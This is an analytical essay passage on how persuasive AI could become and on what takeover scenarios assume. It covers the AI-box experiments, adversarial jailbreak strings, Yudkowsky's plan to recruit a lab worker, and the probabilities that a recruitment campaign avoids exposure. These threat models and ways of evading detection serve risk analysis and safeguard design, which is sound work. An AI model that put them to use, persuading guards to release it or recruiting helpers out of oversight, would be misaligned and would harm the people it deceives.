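Hitler's career provides a rough test of how much his success depended on his skill as a speaker. His party won 2.6% of the vote in 1928, 18.3% in 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932. He had already been a practised speaker for years by 1928, so his skill can't have grown enough to explain a fourteenfold rise in vote share. Over the same period, the number of unemployed Germans rose from about 1.4 million to 5.6 million.

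In 2018 the political scientists Peter Selb and Simon Munzert compared how the Nazi vote changed in places where Hitler had spoken and in similar places where he hadn't. His speeches had a negligible effect across five national elections, except in the 1932 presidential runoff, which followed a very short and one-sided campaign. This is strong evidence that he couldn't convert a hostile town in an evening. The study doesn't measure his effect on readers of national newspapers, on his own organisers, or on the few conservative politicians who made him chancellor in the belief that they could control him.

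Mohammed's life allows a similar comparison. According to the traditional accounts, he preached in Mecca for about a decade and won a small, persecuted following. In Medina, where feuding tribes wanted an outsider to settle their disputes, he soon became the city's leader.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* uses dictators' early ambitions as part of its evidence that skill helped them gain power. Lenin and Hitler wrote down their plans years before they carried them out. Such open pursuit of total power is rare in the general population and much less rare among dictators, which suggests that they succeeded partly by working towards a goal. But ambition could be necessary for becoming a dictator without making success likely. The essay accepts that most people with such ambitions fail, and we would need to know how many of them had equally explicit plans. Lenin also seems not to have expected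 his opportunity so soon. In January 1917 he told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution, and the Tsar fell within two months.

The essay's better argument is that a patient agent doesn't need to predict its opportunity. Lenin failed for years until a war created one. An AI could also wait, or it could back many human candidates at once and put more effort into those who made progress. On this view, skill is largely readiness, and luck matters less to an agent that can make many attempts.

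A single success can't settle whether someone was exceptionally skilled or just lucky, because historians mostly write about the people who succeeded. Suppose that 100,000 people try to take over a country, and that 100 of them are political geniuses with a 1 in 100 chance each, while the rest each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding by luck. On average, the geniuses will produce one success and the others about ten, so a person who has succeeded once has only about a 9% chance of being a genius. If the same person succeeds again somewhere else, starting from nothing, that probability rises to about 91%.

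A first success usually makes the next one easier, so the second has to start from nothing. Napoleon landed in France in March 1815 with about 1,000 men, and the soldiers sent to stop him joined him instead. He reached Paris in under three weeks without a battle. This was an impressive feat of persuasion, but he didn't start from nothing, because those soldiers had served under him for years.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, doubts that extraordinary political talent exists, and argues that no good examples exist of one person succeeding repeatedly in different political environments. Lyndon Johnson may be the best counterexample. Robert Caro's biography describes how he came to dominate student politics at his college, then a club of congressional aides, and then the US Senate. These were different groups of people, and he had little reputation when he entered the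 first two. But he did it largely by winning over individuals, and when he sought the Democratic nomination for president in 1960, he lost heavily to John F. Kennedy.

A complete list of attempts at persuasion, drawn up before anyone knew the results, would be better evidence than any biography. So would cases where chance removes a leader. In 2005 the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident. Economic growth often changed afterwards, especially in autocracies, which is evidence that individual leaders affect events. But the study is about what leaders do with power, and provides little evidence about whether they got it by persuading people.

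### Does persuasion have a low skill ceiling?

Gietelink Oldenziel also offers a general reason to expect a limit. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can't beat a careful child, because either player can force a draw. Chess has a much higher skill ceiling, with far more room to improve. Gietelink Oldenziel argues that high ceilings are rare and mostly occur in formal systems with clear rules, exact scores and little noise. Persuasion has none of these, and people also adapt to it and resist. Political forecasting, a related skill, fits this pattern because even the best forecasters beat others only over fairly short periods.

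Chess ratings make it possible to put rough numbers on this. On the Elo scale, a player rated *D* points above an opponent should score on average

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91. The best human players are more than 1,000 points above an ordinary club player, and the best programs are several hundred points above them.

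In the contests on British policy proposals, coached elite debaters moved people's opinions by an average of 9.7 points and random laypeople by 4.7. Suppose the change in a receiver's opinion has a standard deviation of 20 points, whoever the persuader is. If a debater and a layperson each talked to one receiver, the debater would produce the larger change about 57% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of only about 50 Elo points. The AI's lead over the same layperson would be about 80 Elo points.

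If each conversation counts as one game, these figures make persuasion look more like tic-tac-toe than chess. But if each side talked to 100 receivers and the larger average change won, the debater would win about 96% of the time, a lead of more than 500 points. Noise makes a difference in skill hard to see in a single conversation, but it doesn't make the difference smaller. Poker is also noisy and depends on bluffing opponents who adapt, yet in 2017 a program called Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands.

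Gietelink Oldenziel's points about scoring and adaptation are stronger. A persuader often can't tell what someone now believes, whereas a poker program receives an exact score. Unlike poker players, the people being persuaded can also change the rules when they are losing, since a society can pass a law and a receiver can stop replying. These obstacles slow a persuader's learning and limit what it can do with its skill, but they don't show that the best human is near the limit of persuasive skill.

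Sceptics sometimes argue that evolution has already pushed humans close to the limit of persuasive ability. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that persuading others has long helped people to have children, whereas proving theorems hasn't, so AI should become superhuman at mathematics long before it becomes superhuman at persuasion. The record so far doesn't fit this prediction neatly, because AI models were beating elite debaters in text conversations by early 2026, before most of that year's major proofs. Evolution also didn't prepare people to write 300 words a second, as an AI can.

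### One person, many people and many persuaders

Some people who accept the low ceiling for mass persuasion reject it for individuals. A message to millions has to suit all of them, so its effect may depend on a few broad facts about the public, which competent campaigners already know. A persuader who targets one person can use everything she has posted online and exploit contradictions in what she wants. If she would pay a little to swap A for B, B for C, and C for A, someone who noticed could repeat the swaps and take her money each time, although people tend to notice when they have paid twice for the same thing. The evidence on digital twins is also discouraging for this view so far, since hundreds of facts about a person improved predictions very little.

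Others find mass persuasion more worrying, because a mass movement can tolerate many failures and its converts then pressure everyone else. Gietelink Oldenziel makes the related point that salespeople succeed mostly by finding the right customers and making many attempts. A machine can do both easily, so it could gain a lot of influence even if the limit on persuasive skill is low.

Another reply is that a machine with the combined skills of many persuaders would already surpass any one of them. How much it would gain depends on whether different persuaders win over different people. The table assumes that each persuader succeeds with 5% of the population, and that a machine can imitate all of them and use whichever one works on each person.

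| Who is susceptible | 1 persuader | 10 persuaders | 100 persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with an independent 5% chance each time | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Half the population, with an independent 10% chance each time | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| The same 5% every time | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Fraudsters buy and sell lists of past victims, because someone who has fallen for one scheme is more likely to fall for another. Hypnotic suggestibility is also a stable trait that matters more than who the hypnotist is. Both facts count against the first row. The third row is too pessimistic, since people who ignore a preacher do sometimes fall for a lover or a financial adviser. The second row is probably closest to the truth, but nobody has measured it. Even in the second row, a machine would be ten times as successful as any of the persuaders it copied.

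### The AI-box experiments

A thought experiment about a captive AI led to real trials. People often told Yudkowsky that a dangerous AI would be harmless if it could communicate with its guards only by text, because they could refuse to release it. He proposed to test this by playing the AI while another person played the gatekeeper. The two would talk for at least two hours in a private text channel, and Yudkowsky would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper hadn't released the AI by the end.

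He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July 2002 for $20. Both had said they couldn't imagine what even a superhuman AI could say to make them release it, but both released him. He later played three more games against people who offered thousands of dollars. He won one and lost two, then stopped playing.

After the first two games, Yudkowsky wrote suggested rules. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including being illogical or refusing to play along, but has to keep talking until time is up and can't consult friends. Neither player may reveal anything but the result unless both agree.

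Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re*, an email to a discussion list, defended the secrecy on the grounds that people who read a transcript would say the argument wouldn't have convinced them, and would go on believing that nothing could. This is a fair point, because a persuader might choose a different argument for a different gatekeeper. But the secrecy also prevents anyone from finding out why the gatekeepers gave in, or whether the reason would apply to someone guarding a real AI.

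A few other people have tried the game. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as the AI, against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic in 2013, and one as a gatekeeper. Tuxedage also reported a loss earlier that year and two more soon after the SoundLogic game, and described wins for the AI as exceptions. One reader of the SoundLogic logs confirmed that the game had followed the rules. After some thought, SoundLogic no longer stood by the decision to release the AI, though a real AI would only have needed to persuade SoundLogic temporarily.

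Yudkowsky rightly calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%, even if the gatekeepers were typical of people in general. These five were not typical, because they had volunteered and were interested in the subject. A gatekeeper who gave in lost at most some money and pride, and knew that no AI would escape. The rules also guaranteed that the gatekeeper would listen for two hours and take no advice, which removed much of what makes persuasion hard outside the experiment.

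The losses are equally weak evidence that a real AI would fail, because the AI player was an ordinary human with a couple of hours, while a real system might have months and know far more. Prisons don't leave the decision to release someone to one guard, which weakens the argument sceptics sometimes make that prisoners rarely talk their way out, even though they are as intelligent as their guards and have years to work on them. Yudkowsky suggested testing a committee of gatekeepers. If each member independently had a 60% chance of giving in, the AI would persuade an entire committee of three 22% of the time and an entire committee of five 8% of the time. The chance would be higher if the first to give in helped to persuade the rest.

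The games show that at least two people were wrong about what could persuade them. Yudkowsky argues that when people can't think of an argument that would convince them, they have only run a mental search that hasn't found one yet. That is true, but the search would also fail if no such argument existed. Failing to imagine a persuasive message is therefore weak evidence against its existence and no evidence for it.

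### From a brain state to a sentence

Being able to make a person do anything at all would require much more than winning the AI-box game. The usual argument that such control is possible relies on the claim that every possible act has some brain state behind it. That claim is almost certainly right, but it doesn't follow that any words would produce that state. A phone running a chess program would play an illegal move if its memory contained the right pattern, but no series of legal moves by its opponent can create that pattern unless the program has a bug.

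A very narrow channel can be enough to exploit a program's bugs. In 2014 a team of enthusiasts made the video game *Super Mario World* run two other games, Pong and Snake, using only button presses sent through the controller ports. They had prepared on an exact copy of the game, which they could pause, inspect and rewind as often as they liked. Every copy of the game behaves the same way, whereas human brains all differ and nobody can rewind one. Whether brains have comparable bugs depends on how they are built, and the argument from possible states can't settle that.

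At least one kind of sensory input can disrupt a human brain regardless of what the person wants. In December 1997, flashing red and blue lights in an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* sent nearly 700 Japanese children to hospital, many of them with seizures. But only a small minority of viewers were vulnerable, and causing a seizure falls far short of controlling a deliberate act.

Adversarial inputs to neural networks are the closest analogy to superhuman persuasion through words. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues searched for strings of mostly meaningless text that would make chatbots answer requests they were trained to refuse. They found the strings using open models, whose parameters they could read, then tried them on commercial models they couldn't inspect. The attack succeeded on 88% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only about 2% of requests to Claude 2. The researchers suspected that it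 worked so well on GPT-3.5 because one of the open models was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

So some strings of text can control a mind-like system, and they can work on a system the attacker has never inspected if it is similar enough to one the attacker has. To target a human, the attacker would need a model that shares the target's weaknesses. Researchers have come close to this for vision, where altered pictures made people report the wrong animal, but not for decisions that people care about. A human reader also has a defence that those chatbots lacked, since she would stop reading a page of gibberish.

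Text conveys information slowly, which limits some kinds of control more than others. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per letter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Someone reading 240 words a minute therefore takes in about 1,400 bits a minute, or roughly 170,000 in two hours. Specifying one exact state of titotal's simplified brain would require a billion bits, which would take about 16 months to read without sleep, and the brain would keep changing in the meantime.

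But a persuader doesn't need one exact state, because a vast number of different states would lead Anna to open the door. If someone shouts "Fire!", she will open it at once. The shout carries only a few bits, and her brain supplies the rest, including the fear and the knowledge of where the door is. Caplan's ten words would carry about 60 bits. If they had a drastic effect, nearly all of it would have to come from something already present in the listener, and Caplan is in effect saying that nothing in him would produce such an effect.

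A longer conversation can also change the dispositions that a persuader could trigger. Schools, religions and psychotherapists do this mostly with words, and some people end up wanting things they would once have rejected. But it usually takes months or years of the person's cooperation, and in that time she also hears from her family, friends and anyone else who wants to change her mind.

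## What AI takeover scenarios assume about persuasion

Most AI takeover scenarios depend on certain people doing certain things, such as running an errand, signing a contract or failing to object, but they don't require the AI to control anyone's mind. How persuasive the AI has to be depends on what it asks for and whom it asks.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists "social manipulation" among six abilities that could give an AI an overwhelming advantage. An AI could use it to recruit supporters, persuade the people confining it to let it out, or persuade governments and organisations to adopt a policy. These uses vary greatly in difficulty. An AI looking for supporters can ignore anyone who isn't interested, while one that wants to be let out has to persuade whoever is in charge. Bostrom also argues that an AI good enough at improving its own intelligence could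 acquire the other five abilities, so it might not need to be persuasive at the start.

In 2022 Yudkowsky described a plan that requires much less persuasion. An AI with internet access orders biological materials, then pays or persuades someone who doesn't know it is an AI to do some simple laboratory work with them. This produces a microscopic factory that builds better machines, which eventually kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound because he expects a real superintelligence to think of something better.

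### A plan in which persuasion is the easy part

titotal, the computational physicist who argued that nobody could simulate a brain exactly, divided Yudkowsky's plan into five steps. For each one, titotal guessed whether an AI could succeed within a few tries and with almost no experiments.

| Step | titotal's guess |
|---|---|
| Get someone to do the laboratory work without raising suspicion | Easy |
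| Design a first microscopic factory that works | Unlikely to be possible |
| Design a second, better factory | Impossible without mistakes, but mistakes would cost little |
| Design a weapon that works on every human body | Probably impossible |
| Coordinate the weapon across the whole planet | Probably impossible |

Persuasion is easy here because the AI only has to pass for human in a few brief exchanges, which titotal thought AI could already do. Someone might still notice something was wrong, and titotal doubts any amount of planning could rule that out.

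titotal puts the chance that at least one step is impractical above 99%. If persuasion were certain to work and the other four steps each had an independent 32% chance, the whole plan would work about 1% of the time. But the steps aren't independent, because several of them depend on simulating matter accurately. If a single advance in simulation would make all four possible, and had a 32% chance of happening, the plan would also have a 32% chance. titotal's confidence therefore has to come mostly from the difficulty of the physics, since the number of steps alone can't justify it.

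This plan could work even if no AI could out-argue a champion debater, because the worker does an ordinary-looking job, perhaps for ordinary pay, and never has to give up a belief or act against their values. The same was true of the Arup employee who paid the fraudsters.

titotal also argues that an AI that can't calculate everything in advance has to experiment, which takes time, produces mistakes and gives people chances to notice. This applies to persuasion as well. Every approach to a stranger is an experiment, and the stranger can tell somebody about it.

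### Whom the AI has to persuade

| What the plan needs | Example | Persuasive ability required |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone willing to do an ordinary-looking task | Paid laboratory work | That of an ordinary recruiter |
| Some committed followers out of millions of people | A movement that works for the AI | That of a cult leader, but only with susceptible people |
| One chosen person who acts against their duty | A guard who releases the AI | Unknown, and with some people perhaps no ability would be enough |
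| Lasting support from most of a society | A public that keeps voting to give AI more power | More than any human has shown by words alone |

The earlier sections give the strongest evidence for the first two rows. AI can already persuade strangers to sign petitions and donate small sums, and some users have rearranged their lives around a chatbot without anyone intending it. Nobody has tested the third row with a real AI and real stakes.

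The persuasion in the last row is hard to achieve because its effect has to last despite opposition. In the contests with human persuaders, most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded when the researchers asked again months later. Preventing a society from acting is much easier than keeping its support. If 53% of voters favour a new safeguard, persuading one voter in thirty to switch from support to opposition is enough to defeat it.

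### When many attempts can replace skill

Suppose an AI needs one helper and doesn't care who it is. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A persuader that succeeds with one person in 1,000 needs 2,302 attempts to have a 90% chance of finding a helper, while one that succeeds with one person in ten needs 22. That difference would be decisive for a human recruiter but matters little for a machine that can hold thousands of conversations at once.

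The calculation changes if a failed attempt can expose the whole campaign. Suppose that after each failure there is a probability *d* that the person reports it and the authorities shut everything down. Each attempt then ends in success with probability *p*, in exposure with probability (1 − *p*)*d*, or in another attempt. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance that success comes before exposure is

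*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

| Success rate per attempt | No failure exposes the campaign | 1 failure in 1,000 does | 1 in 100 does | 1 in 10 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 100% | 99% | 92% | 53% |

When a failed attempt can expose the campaign, more attempts can't make up for a lack of skill. The outcome depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed compared with how likely it is to expose the campaign. Making it easier to report strange requests can therefore protect people even if it makes nobody harder to persuade. The formula assumes one attempt at a time, though. If thousands of people get the request on the same day, a warning may come too late to prevent the first success, but it could still stop whatever the helper was recruited to do.

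Failures can also share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody will agree to the request, perhaps because a recent news story has taught everyone to recognise it. Otherwise, each attempt has a 2 in 1,000 chance of success. The average is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts succeeds falls from 99% to about 50%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 50%.

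The results of repeated attempts to persuade the same person nearly always depend on that person's character and circumstances. Suppose 5% of people are susceptible to a request and have a 20% chance of agreeing each time they hear it, while the rest never agree. A persuader that asks 100 different people once each has a 63% chance of at least one success, compared with about 5% if it asks one chosen person 100 times.

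The more helpers an AI needs, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. If each helper has a 5% chance of talking to the authorities within a year, the chance that all of them stay silent is 60% with ten helpers but less than 1% with 100. The AI could avoid this by recruiting people who don't think they have anything to hide, either because they misunderstand what they are doing or because they openly support it.

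### Would slightly superhuman persuasion be enough?

Some people argue that an AI only slightly more persuasive than the best humans could take power. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whole industries, which is how Stalin got an atomic bomb. An AI that wanted factories and power stations would need no more authority than those dictators had, and it could gain that authority by helping an ambitious human to rule. Modern surveillance would also make obedience easier to check. On this view, influence over the leadership of one large AI company might be more useful than influence over a government, because software written by the company's models runs almost everywhere and hundreds of millions of people talk to its chatbot.

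In another version of the argument, a handful of capable people become attached to a likeable AI and begin to work together on its behalf because each of them trusts it. The AI doesn't have to be especially clever, since the people supply the skills and much of the initiative. A very mild example is the users attached to GPT-4o whose protests led OpenAI to restore it. But those users were asking for a product they liked, which is far from helping an AI seize power.

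The usual reply is that power is like an efficient market. If there were an easy way to get it, ambitious people would already have used it, and their rivals would have learned to stop them. People also adapt to things they can't explain, so a society may start to resist as soon as something odd happens, unlike a computer with a security flaw, which stays vulnerable until someone fixes it.

The comparison with a market is weak for a newcomer with unprecedented abilities, because competition removes only the opportunities that existing competitors can exploit. The point about adaptation is stronger, but it depends on people noticing in time and agreeing on what to do. Revolutions have succeeded in societies where many people wanted to prevent them. Adaptation may also help everyone persuade better. If all sides get equally good AI, power might become more evenly spread, or it might go to whoever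 owns the most computers.

A sceptic can also point out that a persuasive AI in power would have to keep humans cooperating while it still needed them to run the power stations. One answer is that it would convince people that AI was safe and encourage them to build robots, after which it would no longer need them. But people would probably also trust AI and build robots if AI really were safe, so public confidence is weak evidence of safety. Telling the two cases apart would require tests that an unsafe AI couldn't pass by being persuasive, like the colour-blind verifier's test with the two balls.

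### Lasting harm without an AI that wants power

In 2020 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described how AI persuasion tools could be dangerous even if no AI seeks power. He expected people to use AI to persuade others, for example by analysing which messages work, choosing what others see, or coaching someone through a conversation. Political and religious movements would use these tools to win converts and keep existing members. The largest movements would have better tools because they had the most money and data, and the world might end up with fewer and stronger ideologies.

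Kokotajlo argued that small improvements in persuasion could matter, though he didn't expect sudden or massive ones. If a message spreads 10% better than a rival each time people pass it on, and both start with the same reach, then after 20 rounds it reaches nearly seven times as many new people per round, as long as neither runs out of people to reach.

The harm he feared most was that societies would become worse at recognising and solving problems, including the problem of controlling AI. He argued that the important date in an AI takeover is when it becomes too late to prevent it, which could be long before any AI gives an order. That date comes sooner if people can no longer agree that there is a danger. He gave about a 5% chance that this problem was more important than AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

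Optimists reply that if every side has a tool for finding good arguments, the side with the truth should gain the most. One commenter pointed out that print and radio began under the control of a few people and became more truthful as more voices joined. Kokotajlo accepts that science, stock markets and sports betting tend towards the truth, but not that politics or religion do. In science and betting, mistakes are eventually exposed and the people who made them suffer for it, whereas a voter who believes something false about a distant country usually faces no consequences.

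Later evidence supports some of Kokotajlo's argument. He imagined tools that learn which sequence of remarks works on each demographic group, but so far personalisation has helped much less than supplying many facts. What has happened with users who became attached to chatbots fits the idea that AI could help a movement keep its members, although nobody has measured this effect on movements. Harm of this kind would be slow and hard to attribute, so a lack of dramatic incidents is only weak evidence against it.

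### Who has to prove what

titotal thinks that people who predict an AI takeover should show that each step of some plan is computationally feasible. Critics reply that this is the wrong standard for safety. When engineers prove that a cipher is secure, they prove it within a model of the attack, and attackers have broken such ciphers by measuring how long a device takes to do its calculations, which the model left out. By the same reasoning, proving that an AI couldn't guess a password from a chat shows only that it would have to get past the lock in some other way.

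titotal answers with an absurd example. Suppose someone claims that a newly started AI confined to one computer could kill everybody within a minute by producing a burst of gamma rays. If a physicist shows that this is impossible, the person can say that a cleverer AI would think of something else. No argument could ever defeat that reply, so it can't be evidence that a workable plan exists. titotal believes that no plan would guarantee success, though there may be one with a 0.01% chance.

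Another critic compares the AI to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. People can expect Carlsen to beat an amateur without predicting his moves or assuming he will play perfectly. The comparison is a good reason not to demand a complete plan of a takeover, but chess players start with equal forces. Carlsen would lose to a careful amateur if he began with only a king and two pawns. An AI would start with great advantages in speed and knowledge, but without a body, legal rights or money of its own, and it is hard to say how those balance out.

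Complexity theory can't rule out an AI as capable as the most capable people, since such people exist. Many cooperating copies of such an AI might gradually take over decisions that people now make. They wouldn't need extraordinary persuasion, because businesses already have good reasons to hand work to AI.

Much of this dispute comes from people asking two different questions. Someone estimating the probability of a takeover needs to know how hard the steps are. Titotal's analysis helps with that but can't settle the matter, because it covers only one plan. If there were 50 other plans, each with an independent 1% chance of being feasible, the chance that at least one was feasible would be about 40%. But many plans share the same difficult steps, so the actual figure would be lower.

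Safeguard designers should assume a capable but not unlimited opponent. Cryptographers, for example, assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key, but can't guess a long random key. Persuasion has few limits that firm, and nobody has measured how hard a guard is to persuade. A safeguard that nobody can get past just by talking is safer than one that depends on the guard's resistance, however persuasive AI turns out to be.

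### What AI developers have decided

AI companies have had to set risk thresholds for persuasion before the debate about its limits is settled. In December 2023 OpenAI made persuasion one of four risks it would track in its models, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. The highest risk level for persuasion was for a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk".

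In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks it tracks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only risks of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI says persuasion doesn't fit the criteria, but doesn't specify which ones it fails. It instead addresses persuasion by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

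Persuasive ability is fairly easy to measure, as the experiments show, but it is much harder to establish that a higher score makes severe harm more likely. The requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy may also exclude the slow damage Kokotajlo described, unless someone can show that the damage would be permanent.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to dropping persuasion entirely. He also criticised defending only against dangers one can describe in detail, especially where AI acts on its own. The dispute with titotal raised the same issue, but here a company's rules depend on the answer.

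OpenAI still covers some persuasion under "long-range autonomy," which it lists as a subject for research. The term means a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. These actions include social engineering, which is tricking people into giving access or information. OpenAI therefore treats persuasion as one step in a larger plan, much as titotal does.

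Manipulation returned to OpenAI's published policies in 2026, in a separate document. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new framework makes "harmful manipulation" one of four categories, and includes election interference and influence operations in it. The other three each have three risk levels, but manipulation has none. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

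In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework. The changes it describes concern monitoring, security and alignment, and the paper doesn't mention persuasion.

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the abilities it considers critical. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). According to Google DeepMind (2026), these tests measure how readily a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds, including how it affects their behavior.

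Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) keeps the category but calls it exploratory. A model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, making severe harm more likely. Google recommends the same security against theft for such a model as for one that gives serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It argues against costlier protection because manipulation would do its harm more slowly and society could defend itself. Google is thus using the argument that societies adapt to set a security standard. That argument would fail if manipulation damaged people's ability to recognise the problem, as Kokotajlo feared.

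Google also classes manipulation as misuse by a person who uses the model to manipulate others. Its thresholds for models that might act against their developers' wishes concern stealth, situational awareness and the ability to speed up AI research, and none mentions persuasion. Yudkowsky's laboratory plan would probably not count as manipulation under Google's definition either, because someone who takes an ordinary-looking job hasn't substantially changed their beliefs.
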